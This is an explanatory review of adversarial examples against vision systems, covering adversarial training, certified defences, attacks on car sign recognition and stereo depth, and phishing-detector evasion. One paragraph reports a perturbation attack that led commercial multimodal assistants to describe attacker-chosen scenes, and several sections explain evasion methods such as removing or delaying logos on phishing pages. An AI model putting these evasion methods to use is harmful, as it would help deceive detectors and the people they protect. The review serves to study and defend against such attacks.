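A common variant, TRADES, trains on labeled ordinary images and adds a penalty for differences between the model's outputs on each original image and its attacked version. The weight of the penalty sets the balance between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on attacked ones.

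Training with a multi-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per step, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. A one-step attack takes much less, but training with it can collapse, meaning that the model still resists the one-step attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones. The training loss does not reveal the collapse. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a one-step method collapsed about half the time. With a safeguard added, none of the four runs on a small CIFAR-10 network collapsed. Their robust accuracy under one strong set of attacks was 50.4%, compared with 50.5% for multi-step training.

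Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose a classifier can rely on either of two features. A faint texture indicates the right label for 95% of images, but an attacker can always reverse it. The object's shape indicates the right label for only 85%, but the attacker cannot change it. Ordinary training favours the texture, which gives 95% accuracy without an attack and 0% with one. Adversarial training favours the shape, which gives 85% in both cases. More data would not remove this loss of accuracy, because the attacker could still reverse the texture. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) also finds that, in a simplified mathematical model, the loss can persist even with unlimited data.

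*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy by comparing 186 published robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On ordinary images, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For about half of the models, Bunzel found no published figure for the same design and used the figure for a related design. Without those models, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points and the other two barely change.

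### Progress within the bound

Robust models need far more training data than the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on those images and used it to generate 50 million more, labelling each with the class they had requested (*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, 2023). Generated images made up four fifths of each training batch. The resulting classifier had 93.3% accuracy on ordinary images and 70.7% under AutoAttack. The best earlier model without outside data had reached 88.7% and 66.1%, using 100 million images from an older diffusion model. People cannot tell the two generators' images apart, but the newer generator has a better FID, 1.97 compared with 3.17.

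Bartoldson and colleagues investigated how far this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the loss with the formula

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E .$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. The fit determines the other values, and $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generated images. $E$ is the loss that would remain with a network of unlimited size and unlimited data.

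Judging by the formula, earlier researchers had used networks too large for their data. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy with the same computation that Wang and colleagues had used for one with 267 million. A larger run reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% accuracy on ordinary images.

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching people would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, very roughly a billion times as many as the largest run used. The extrapolation is too long to be precise, and it assumes that training methods stay the same. But even if the estimate were 1,000 times too high, matching people just by training larger networks on more images would be impractical.

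Progress since then has been slow, at least on RobustBench. In July 2026, Bunzel found that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. All three leaders use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network's internal features after adversarial training.

| Data and limit per pixel value | Leader, ordinary images | Leader, under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
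| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The last column includes models with different designs and more training data, so adversarial training explains only part of the gap. Researchers are still improving adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trained classifiers to form internal representations similar to those of a diffusion model. This consistently worked better than using the generated images alone.

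### Test images that lose their label

Adversarial training keeps the label $y$ for every change in $S$, even one that turns the object into something else. Tramèr and colleagues needed much larger limits to alter digits this way, but Bartoldson and colleagues found such changes in CIFAR-10 photographs at the standard limit of 8 levels.

AutoAttack caused the researchers' best model to misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 then labelled these images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people and the model gave the same wrong label. The rest showed no clear object.

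The standard test therefore counts some reasonable answers as errors. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. The human estimate rises from 90.5% to 96.5%, assuming people would correctly label every image the model did.

There were only three judges, and they knew what the study was about. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so some would be hard to recognise even without an attack. But the same people did about 25% better on the unaltered versions, so the attack caused much of the difficulty. The figure of 90.5% is close to the ceiling that the formula predicted, but with so few judges, the match may be partly luck.

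*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that the score can also be too high under the test's own rules, because AutoAttack may miss changes that a stronger attack would find.

Invalid images may also affect training. In preliminary results, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used during training can produce such images. The model then learns to keep the old label for a picture that now shows something else.

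### What a certificate covers

The proof behind a certified defence covers only a stated set of changes. One widely used method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if a share $p$ of the noisy copies receive that label, where $p$ is more than half, no change with an $L_2$ norm below

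$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius $R$ is about 0.64, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Brightening every value in a 224 × 224 colour photograph by one level out of 255 produces a change with norm $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255\approx1.52$, more than twice the radius. The classifier would probably still give the same answer, but the proof does not guarantee it.

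In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested a smoothed classifier with $\sigma=0.5$ on their StyleGAN images of cars and cats. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on images with altered noise values and 21.7% on images with altered style values. The attack stopped changing each image as soon as it had fooled a model, so a longer search could have lowered the last two figures further. These results don't contradict the classifier's robustness proof, as was also true of the latent search that fooled certified digit classifiers.

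### Attacks that the training left out

Adversarial training has a similar limitation because the maximum in its formula is taken only over the changes in $S$. Poursaeed and colleagues trained scene classifiers on LSUN photographs, each against a different attack, and then tested every classifier on all the attacks. The table shows their accuracy. The warping attack shifts pixels slightly, and the perceptual attack, from Laidlaw and colleagues, limits LPIPS.

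| Attack used in training | No attack | PGD | Warping | Recolouring | Perceptual | StyleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Warping | 76.3% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% | 18.3% |
| StyleGAN | 89.5% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% | 78.4% |

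The classifier trained on PGD gained some resistance to recolouring but almost none to warping, perceptual changes or StyleGAN images. The classifiers trained on warping and recolouring resisted little except the attack they were trained on. The classifier trained on perceptual changes was protected against a much broader range of attacks, but it lost the most accuracy on unaltered images.

Protection can be narrow even within one type of attack. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over half of a classifier's training photographs. This protected the classifier against patterns with new shapes but not against patterns with new colours. Six people sorted photographs with such patterns into ten classes with more than 93% accuracy, even when the patterns were densest.

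Zimmerli and colleagues also tested 36 image models on six kinds of visible change, including patterns, artistic styles and added objects. Attack success was 13.4 percentage points lower with a tenfold increase in model size and 3.2 points lower with a tenfold increase in training data. The changes fooled the best model, DINOv2-G, only 10.3% of the time. But the researchers did not tailor the changes to each model, so a targeted search would probably succeed more often.

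Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, ran a targeted search against four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They chose two classifiers, $f$ and $g$, and two labels, $A$ and $B$, and searched the inputs of BigGAN for an image $x$ that minimised

$$-\log f(A\mid x)-\log g(B\mid x).$$

The loss is low only if one classifier is confident that the image shows, say, a lion and the other is confident that it shows a golden retriever. The search also limited the latent vector's length to at most 11.5, close to the typical length in training. It produced 1,008 images, and ten people chose between the two labels for each.

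Each classifier agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The classifiers' results are better than they sound because the two being compared always gave opposite answers. Exactly one of them agreed with whichever label a person chose, so the average for the four classifiers had to be 50%. One classifier could still have done much better at the others' expense, as Reznik and colleagues confirmed in a simulation, but none did.

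A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used in the search. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more. Reznik and colleagues conclude that norm-bounded training gives no direct guidance on where class boundaries should lie outside the neighbourhood of genuine photographs.

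However, not all of these images are plausible. BigGAN's input was a mixture of the two classes, and some of the resulting images are ambiguous or hard to describe. Participants could not answer "neither", so their agreement does not show that an image clearly depicted either object.

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how much of the space of images a classifier gets wrong. They adjusted random noise until the classifier was more than 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 classifiers, the more robust ones had lower figures, but even the lowest was far above the figure for real photographs. Most of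 these images look like noise, so they are not plausible attacks, but they show how poorly the training constrains a classifier outside realistic images.

### Training on generated attacks

If the set $S$ is too narrow, a defender can widen it with a generative model. In Generative Adversarial Training, Poursaeed and colleagues used their StyleGAN attack to generate half of the training images. They altered different groups of the generator's layers separately to vary the changes. They discarded any image that needed more than ten steps to fool the classifier, because long searches tend to produce unrealistic images.

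The last row of the earlier table shows the StyleGAN classifier's results on LSUN scenes. The classifier averaged 42.1% accuracy against the four attacks it wasn't trained on, compared with 13.0% for the PGD classifier on the four attacks new to it. PGD training was still better against PGD itself, and the StyleGAN classifier failed on more than 70% of the perceptual attacks.

Unlike norm-bounded training, the method slightly improved accuracy on clean images.

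| Task | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, generated attacks | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, generated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes | 88.9% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| Celebrity faces, by gender | 95.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| Labelling each pixel of a scene | 67.9% | 69.1% | 2.7% | 60.2% |

It also helped a little on shifted data. A classifier trained to separate LSUN cars from LSUN cats improved from 91.4% to 92.0% when tested on ImageNet photographs of cars and cats.

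Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the gains on clean images to the realism of the attacks, but some of the gain may come from having more images. In tests of RiskyDiff on CIFAR-100, for example, generated images without any attack produced most of the improvement. The improvements are also small enough that another training run might give a somewhat different result.

Training on less suitable images can lower accuracy on clean ones. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained classifiers on images from Song and colleagues' latent search, accuracy on clean images fell from 99.5% to 98.2% on handwritten digits, from 97.8% to 96.4% on house numbers and from 98.0% to 96.9% on faces. Accuracy on attacked images still rose from 13–16% to 84–86%. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the drop in clean accuracy to lower image quality. Wrong labels are another likely cause, since workers had rejected the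 intended label for many of Song and colleagues' images.

Searching for attacks makes wrong labels more common. Suppose that 2% of a generator's images show the wrong object, and that the classifier misclassifies 5% of the rest. An image that shows the wrong object will usually count as a successful attack, because the classifier correctly disagrees with its label. If the defender keeps only images that "fool" the classifier, the share with wrong labels is

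$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.98\times0.05}\approx29\% .$$

The defender then trains the classifier to make mistakes on almost a third of the added images. Wang and colleagues avoided this for their smallest set by generating five million images, scoring them with an ordinary classifier and keeping the top-scoring fifth for each class. Such a filter removes many wrongly labelled images, but it would also remove most images that fool the classifier. It therefore suits norm-bounded training, where the attacks are made after filtering, better than training on generated attacks.

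### Are large multimodal models more robust?

Multimodal models, which take both images and text, are trained on far more data than an ImageNet classifier, but small perturbations can still fool them. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures within a norm bound so that models would describe a scene of the attacker's choice. They used only freely available image models and did not query the targets. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. Giving the models more time to reason was not a reliable defence and sometimes made the attack more effective. The test did not cover the newer models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released.

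Older attacks would have made resistance look much stronger. One succeeded only 29.1% of the time on GPT-5.4. Similarly, in *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an existing attack succeeded about 69% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, but 33% and 47% on two small GPT-5 models. The newer models seem to resist that attack better, but they may be much less resistant to a stronger one.

Adversarial training can help here too. A multimodal model normally uses an image encoder to process a picture for its language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with adversarially trained encoders on transferred attacks of up to 16 brightness levels. These models were 10–12% more accurate than the closest alternatives, but the test used only 100 images.

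All of these tests used small perturbations. Evidence on naturally difficult pictures comes from ordinary benchmarks, in which nobody optimises an image to deceive the model. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), researchers wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept those that at least one of several earlier models got wrong. The final set has 136 groups of four similar questions, some with pictures and some with text only.

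The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each averaged 85.8%. People answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, even after the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of four people could solve. The leading models are therefore not generally worse than people on these questions, but they tend to fail on different ones. Questions about pictures were the category where people did best and models did worst.

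Across all 18 models, about 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning did little to correct these errors. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A model that has misread a picture may reason from the wrong information, which could also explain why extra reasoning did not stop Nie and colleagues' attack.

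Other benchmarks also find errors in perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of the failures of 24 models on intuitive visual tasks to perception. On tasks that at least five of these models failed, a median of 80% failed for the same reason. An ordinary, unperturbed picture that misleads one model may therefore mislead several others.

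## How much do these attacks matter for systems in use?

Researchers usually require an adversarial example to stay close to a genuine input, or at least to look realistic. A real attacker may not need either, depending on who will see the input and what the attacker wants it to do.

### Who is watching

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by what they are free to submit. The last column of the table restates the paper's categories as parts of plausibility, leaving out feasibility, which every attacker needs.

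| What the attacker may submit | Example | Who sees it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | No convincing case found | Someone who could compare it with the original | Closeness |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match | Viewers who want to watch it | Label preservation |
| Any input that looks normal | A disguise for entering a building despite a ban | Guards | Realism |
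| Any input with a certain kind of content | Spam | The recipient | Label preservation |
| Anything at all | A mask for unlocking a stolen phone | Nobody | Nothing more |

People who stream a pay-per-view match illegally have to get past a program that compares their video with the original. They crop the picture heavily or film a television screen. Their viewers accept the worse picture because they want the attack to succeed.

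An attacker has to be more careful when guards are present. Suppose a camera at a gate compares every visitor's face with a list of banned people. The guards don't know who is on the list, but they check that faces are visible and watch for anything odd. A banned visitor needs a disguise that fools the camera and passes for a real face. It doesn't have to resemble the visitor's own face, because the guards have never seen it. Without guards, the visitor could wear anything that fooled the camera.

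An adversarial image doesn't have to look realistic if nobody reviews it before it is posted. Someone who wants to post a banned picture on a social network only has to get it past an automatic filter. The picture can have a thick border or strange colours as long as other users can tell what it shows. Those users may report it later, but for its content rather than for looking edited.

An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a road sign has easier options than an adversarial sticker. Gilmer and colleagues suggest putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down, which works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. A sticker may last longer, because people can still read the sign and the road authority has less reason to repair it. But wind also blows signs down, so the car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway.

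Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps an attacker, but an attacker who can't be subtle can usually make a larger change or start from a different input. Research on small changes is still informative because a model that fails under them also fails against an attacker who may make large ones, but a model that withstands them may still be insecure.

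### From a file to a printed object

An attacker who submits an image file controls every pixel, but one who puts a sticker on a road sign does not control how it will appear in a car's camera. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, an object $w$ metres wide at a distance of $z$ metres appears $1{,}000\,w/z$ pixels wide. A detail 5 centimetres wide therefore spans ten pixels from 5 metres away but only one from 50 metres. The angle and the light also change as the car approaches.

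The attacker therefore looks for a pattern $p$ that works on average over many simulated views:

$$\min_p\ \ \mathbb{E}_t\big[\ell(f(t(x,p)),y_{\text{wrong}})\big]+\lambda\,R(p).$$

Here $t$ puts the pattern on the object $x$ and applies a random distance, angle and brightness, $f$ is the model and $\ell$ is its loss for the wrong label. $R$ penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. This method is called expectation over transformation, and the same averaging defeats randomised defences. As in NatADiff, averaging weakens fine patterns, so the search tends to produce bold shapes, which people notice.

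To make the patch look more natural, the attacker can replace $p$ with $G(z)$, the output of a generative model, and search over the latent vector $z$. A generator trained on pictures of flowers would give a patch that looks like an ordinary T-shirt print. Like any plausibility requirement, this restriction can weaken the best possible attack but cannot strengthen it, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the setting. A loud abstract print on a T-shirt already attracts little attention, so switching to flowers would help the wearer little. Even a realistic flower would look out of place on a stop sign.

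### Traffic signs and cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether such attacks work on cars more generally. They drove four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 towards real signs with printed patches on them. An attack succeeded if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

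They reproduced three published attacks that had already transferred between models in the physical world. One was RP2, the method behind Eykholt and colleagues' graffiti-like stickers. For each attack, they used two freely available detection models as substitutes for the cars' own models to make patches, which they put on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Because some of the cars recognise only one of these signs, there were 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, and they tried each three times.

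| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful combinations made the same car miss a stop sign on all three attempts. That car still recognised the speed limit sign every time. The attack with the best published transfer rate never worked, although its designers had fooled a commercial car with it.

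Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign and forgot it only after passing its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose there are $n$ such moments, and the attack works at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chances of hiding a real sign and of making the car see a false one are then

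$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^n,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-p)^n .$$

With $p=0.5$ and $n=10$, the attacker hides a sign 0.1% of the time but makes a false one appear 99.9% of the time. The gap would be smaller with real camera frames, because they resemble one another. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks that succeeded roughly 50% to 90% of the time by the usual measures succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with white-box access.

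But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car that the attacks fooled has this memory and the only car without it resisted every attack. The commercial models may differ too much from the substitutes for the attacks to transfer.

The tests also don't rule out more effective attacks. An attack that works a third of the time could easily fail three times in a row. The cars drove at 5 mph, so they had about 22 seconds to detect a sign from 50 metres away, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. An attacker could also buy the same model of car and adjust the patch until it worked. And the road tests covered only attacks that hide signs, whereas memory makes it easier to create false ones.

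Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous, because they counted every car sold by five brands but tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Stripes that change distances

Some vehicles and robots measure distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two pictures, while a distant one hardly moves. If the cameras are $B$ metres apart, the focal length is $F$ pixels and the object shifts by $d$ pixels, its distance is

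$$Z=\frac{FB}{d}.$$

With $F=1{,}000$ and $B=0.3$, a shift of 30 pixels means a distance of 10 metres. To find the shift, the system looks for the part of the right-hand picture that matches the left-hand one. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 pixels (15 metres) and 40 pixels (7.5 metres) match almost as well as 30.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes experiments on this weakness led by computer scientist Sara Rampazzi. Her team found it in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind it misjudged part of the vehicle as closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Even a small pattern could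 cause this error if it was in the right place.

Fences and other regularly spaced objects can have the same effect without an attacker. Such scenes are realistic, and people can easily see roughly how far away the fence is. A defence that looked only for signs of tampering would miss them. Rampazzi's team instead changed the matching software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to these patterns. They tested these defences in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled site. The university's announcement gives no success rates for the attack or the defences.

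Repeating a pattern does not always fool a depth model. *DepthVanish* (2025) tried a patch with a simply repeated pattern, and the model put it at 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7, probably because the edges of a patch and its surroundings still match in only one way. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that the most effective patches combined repeated blocks with many gaps and sharp detail. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered a whole object with a printed texture that made it blend into the background in the depth estimate. Such textures made a full driving system miss obstacles and plan routes badly. All of these results come from researchers' demonstrations rather than accidents on public roads.

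### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no evidence that an attacker had used gradients in any incident. They then examined data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords.

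In July 2022 alone, this detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which then needed human review. Most were unlike anything in its training data. Vassilev and colleagues put the number of uncertain pages at 4,600 and say that the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had used simple methods, such as cropping, masking or blurring pictures.

This search could easily have missed gradient attacks. It covered pages the detector was unsure about, but a good gradient attack makes a model confidently wrong, so the page would never reach an analyst. An incident database has a similar gap, because victims may never learn how an attacker got through. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that no such attacks occurred. Their evidence shows that attackers often succeed without gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based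 Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about intrusion detection.

Cost helps to explain why. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part of such an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common feature, rather than the optimisation. AI coding agents reduce this cost, so attackers' habits in 2022 may not predict what they will do later.

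Human time matters too, but researchers rarely measure it. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used the fewest queries (320) but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

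*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied simple evasion on a larger scale. The researchers ran seven published detectors on phishing pages from a collection of 451,000 gathered between 2021 and 2023, and analysed 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages had no logo, and others showed one in a different colour. One showed Facebook's name in capitals and a different font.

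Removing a logo works because many of these detectors first identify the brand and then check whether the web address belongs to it. If they don't recognise a brand, they treat the page as harmless. The pages in this study were real, but the detectors were research models, and a missing logo may be due to carelessness rather than deliberate evasion.

There are clearer incidents in face recognition. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of somebody else, often to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. US prosecutors later said that a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences through ID.me's checks, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

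The 80,000 figure counts the attempts that ID.me noticed, so it does not show how many succeeded. Some of these attempts also fall outside the definition of an adversarial example, because a good deepfake may fool a careful person as well as a camera, whereas a mask may fool only the camera.

Accounts of the danger sometimes mix such incidents with experiments. The introduction to Vassilev and colleagues' document lists spectacular failures, including a stop sign that a model classified as a speed limit sign and people who were misidentified because of their glasses, both of which researchers produced in experiments. Nie and colleagues' attack on ten commercial multimodal models was also an experiment, although the models were in public use.

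### Does the victim still believe it?

A phishing page has to evade a detector and then fool a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested both steps. One group of 235 people judged genuine pages and ordinary phishing pages, and another 235 judged genuine pages and phishing pages that had evaded a detector. Some of the evasive phishing pages came from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had found, and Yuan and colleagues made the rest to evade their own detector.

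| Phishing pages | Share that people recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Real pages that had evaded a commercial detector | 63% |
| Made by the researchers, with added typing errors | 85% |
| Made by the researchers, with three other kinds of change | 50–56% |

Evading detection apparently made the real attackers' pages less plausible, since people recognised them as phishing more often than they recognised ordinary phishing pages. The comparison is imperfect because these pages imitated eight brands and the ordinary ones fifteen. Evasion doesn't always make a page less plausible, though. Adding a new background image, a visible password or a row of small pictures at the bottom of the page made no significant difference to how often people recognised the phishing. The background changed far more pixels than a typing error does, so the size of a change was again a poor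 guide to what people notice.

The participants knew that the study was about phishing, so people in everyday use would probably recognise fewer of all these pages.

An attacker can also leave the finished page unchanged and exploit the timing of the detector's screenshot, which some detectors take about two seconds after a page starts to load. In *I can't recognize (yet)*, Yuan, Rado and colleagues delayed the logo so that it was incomplete at that moment. When only a quarter of the logo was visible, two detectors that had caught all the original pages caught none of the delayed versions, and a third caught 30%. A fourth, which examines the whole screenshot, seemed to resist the attack, but the researchers traced its apparent resistance to a flaw that an attacker could easily work around.

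The 247 participants in a study trusted 70% of the altered pages. They generally noticed a difference only when parts of a page took more than three seconds to load. The technique is a laboratory demonstration, but it requires no model, gradient or queries. Adversarial training would not help, because the classifier never receives the complete logo.

### Choosing a defence

These cases suggest that a defender should first describe the threat to the whole system, including which inputs an attacker can submit, who else will see them, and whether the attacker can try again after failing. Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker or the defender has to move first. A spam filter's operator can collect new attacks and retrain the filter within days. The maker of a car that seldom receives updates has to prepare for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

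Apruzzese and colleagues add the attacker's costs to this description. They argue that a defence is worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. On this view, a purifier that fails against a determined expert could still be useful on a website whose attackers mostly copy one another. It would be a poor choice where a single successful attack is very valuable to the attacker.

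Tests should then cover the kinds of plausibility that matter for that system. For a phishing detector, these include missing logos, new backgrounds, slow loading and norm-bounded changes. For a car, they include fences. Good results on one kind are weak evidence of good results on the others, as Poursaeed and colleagues found when they trained classifiers against different attacks.

Limiting queries slows attacks. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so a limit of 1,000 a day would stop few of them. Song, Go and Jung needed far fewer for their edited photographs. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts, or use a transfer attack, which needs none.

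A defender can also reveal less with each answer. Facebook's spam detection combines machine learning with other methods in four layers and does not return a verdict immediately. The first layers block high-volume attacks, including those that rely on repeated queries. A spammer has to get past every layer and may not learn which one stopped an attempt. Hiding gradients offers less protection, since an attacker can replace them with random guesses, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes.

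Another sensor helps if the same trick does not work on it. Radar does not rely on matching pictures, so painted stripes should not affect it. The car still needs a rule for cases where the sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, stripes can still cause a false stop. If it brakes only when both detect one, an attacker can make it hit something by fooling just one sensor.

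Human review has a similar weakness. If analysts see only the inputs a model is unsure about, they will miss its confident mistakes. Also checking a random sample of accepted inputs would catch some of these mistakes, though the sample would seldom include rare attacks. Reviewers also need enough information. Participants in Yuan and colleagues' study saw only screenshots and recognised about half of the ordinary phishing pages, whereas an analyst can also check who owns the web address.

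Official advice in the United States is voluntary. The document by Vassilev and colleagues, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2025, does not set an acceptable level of risk. Vassilev and colleagues name three defences against evasion as the most promising: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of a model's output. They warn that the first two reduce accuracy and the third takes a lot of computation, and they call for tests against strong adaptive attacks.

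These defences suit laboratory attacks better than the incidents in the same document. Developers mostly apply them to small changes to a given input, but the fraudsters wore wigs and masks, and the phishers cropped and blurred their pictures. A company facing attacks like these would probably gain more from training on the evasions it has already caught, and from adding a check on applicants' identity that does not depend on the face.
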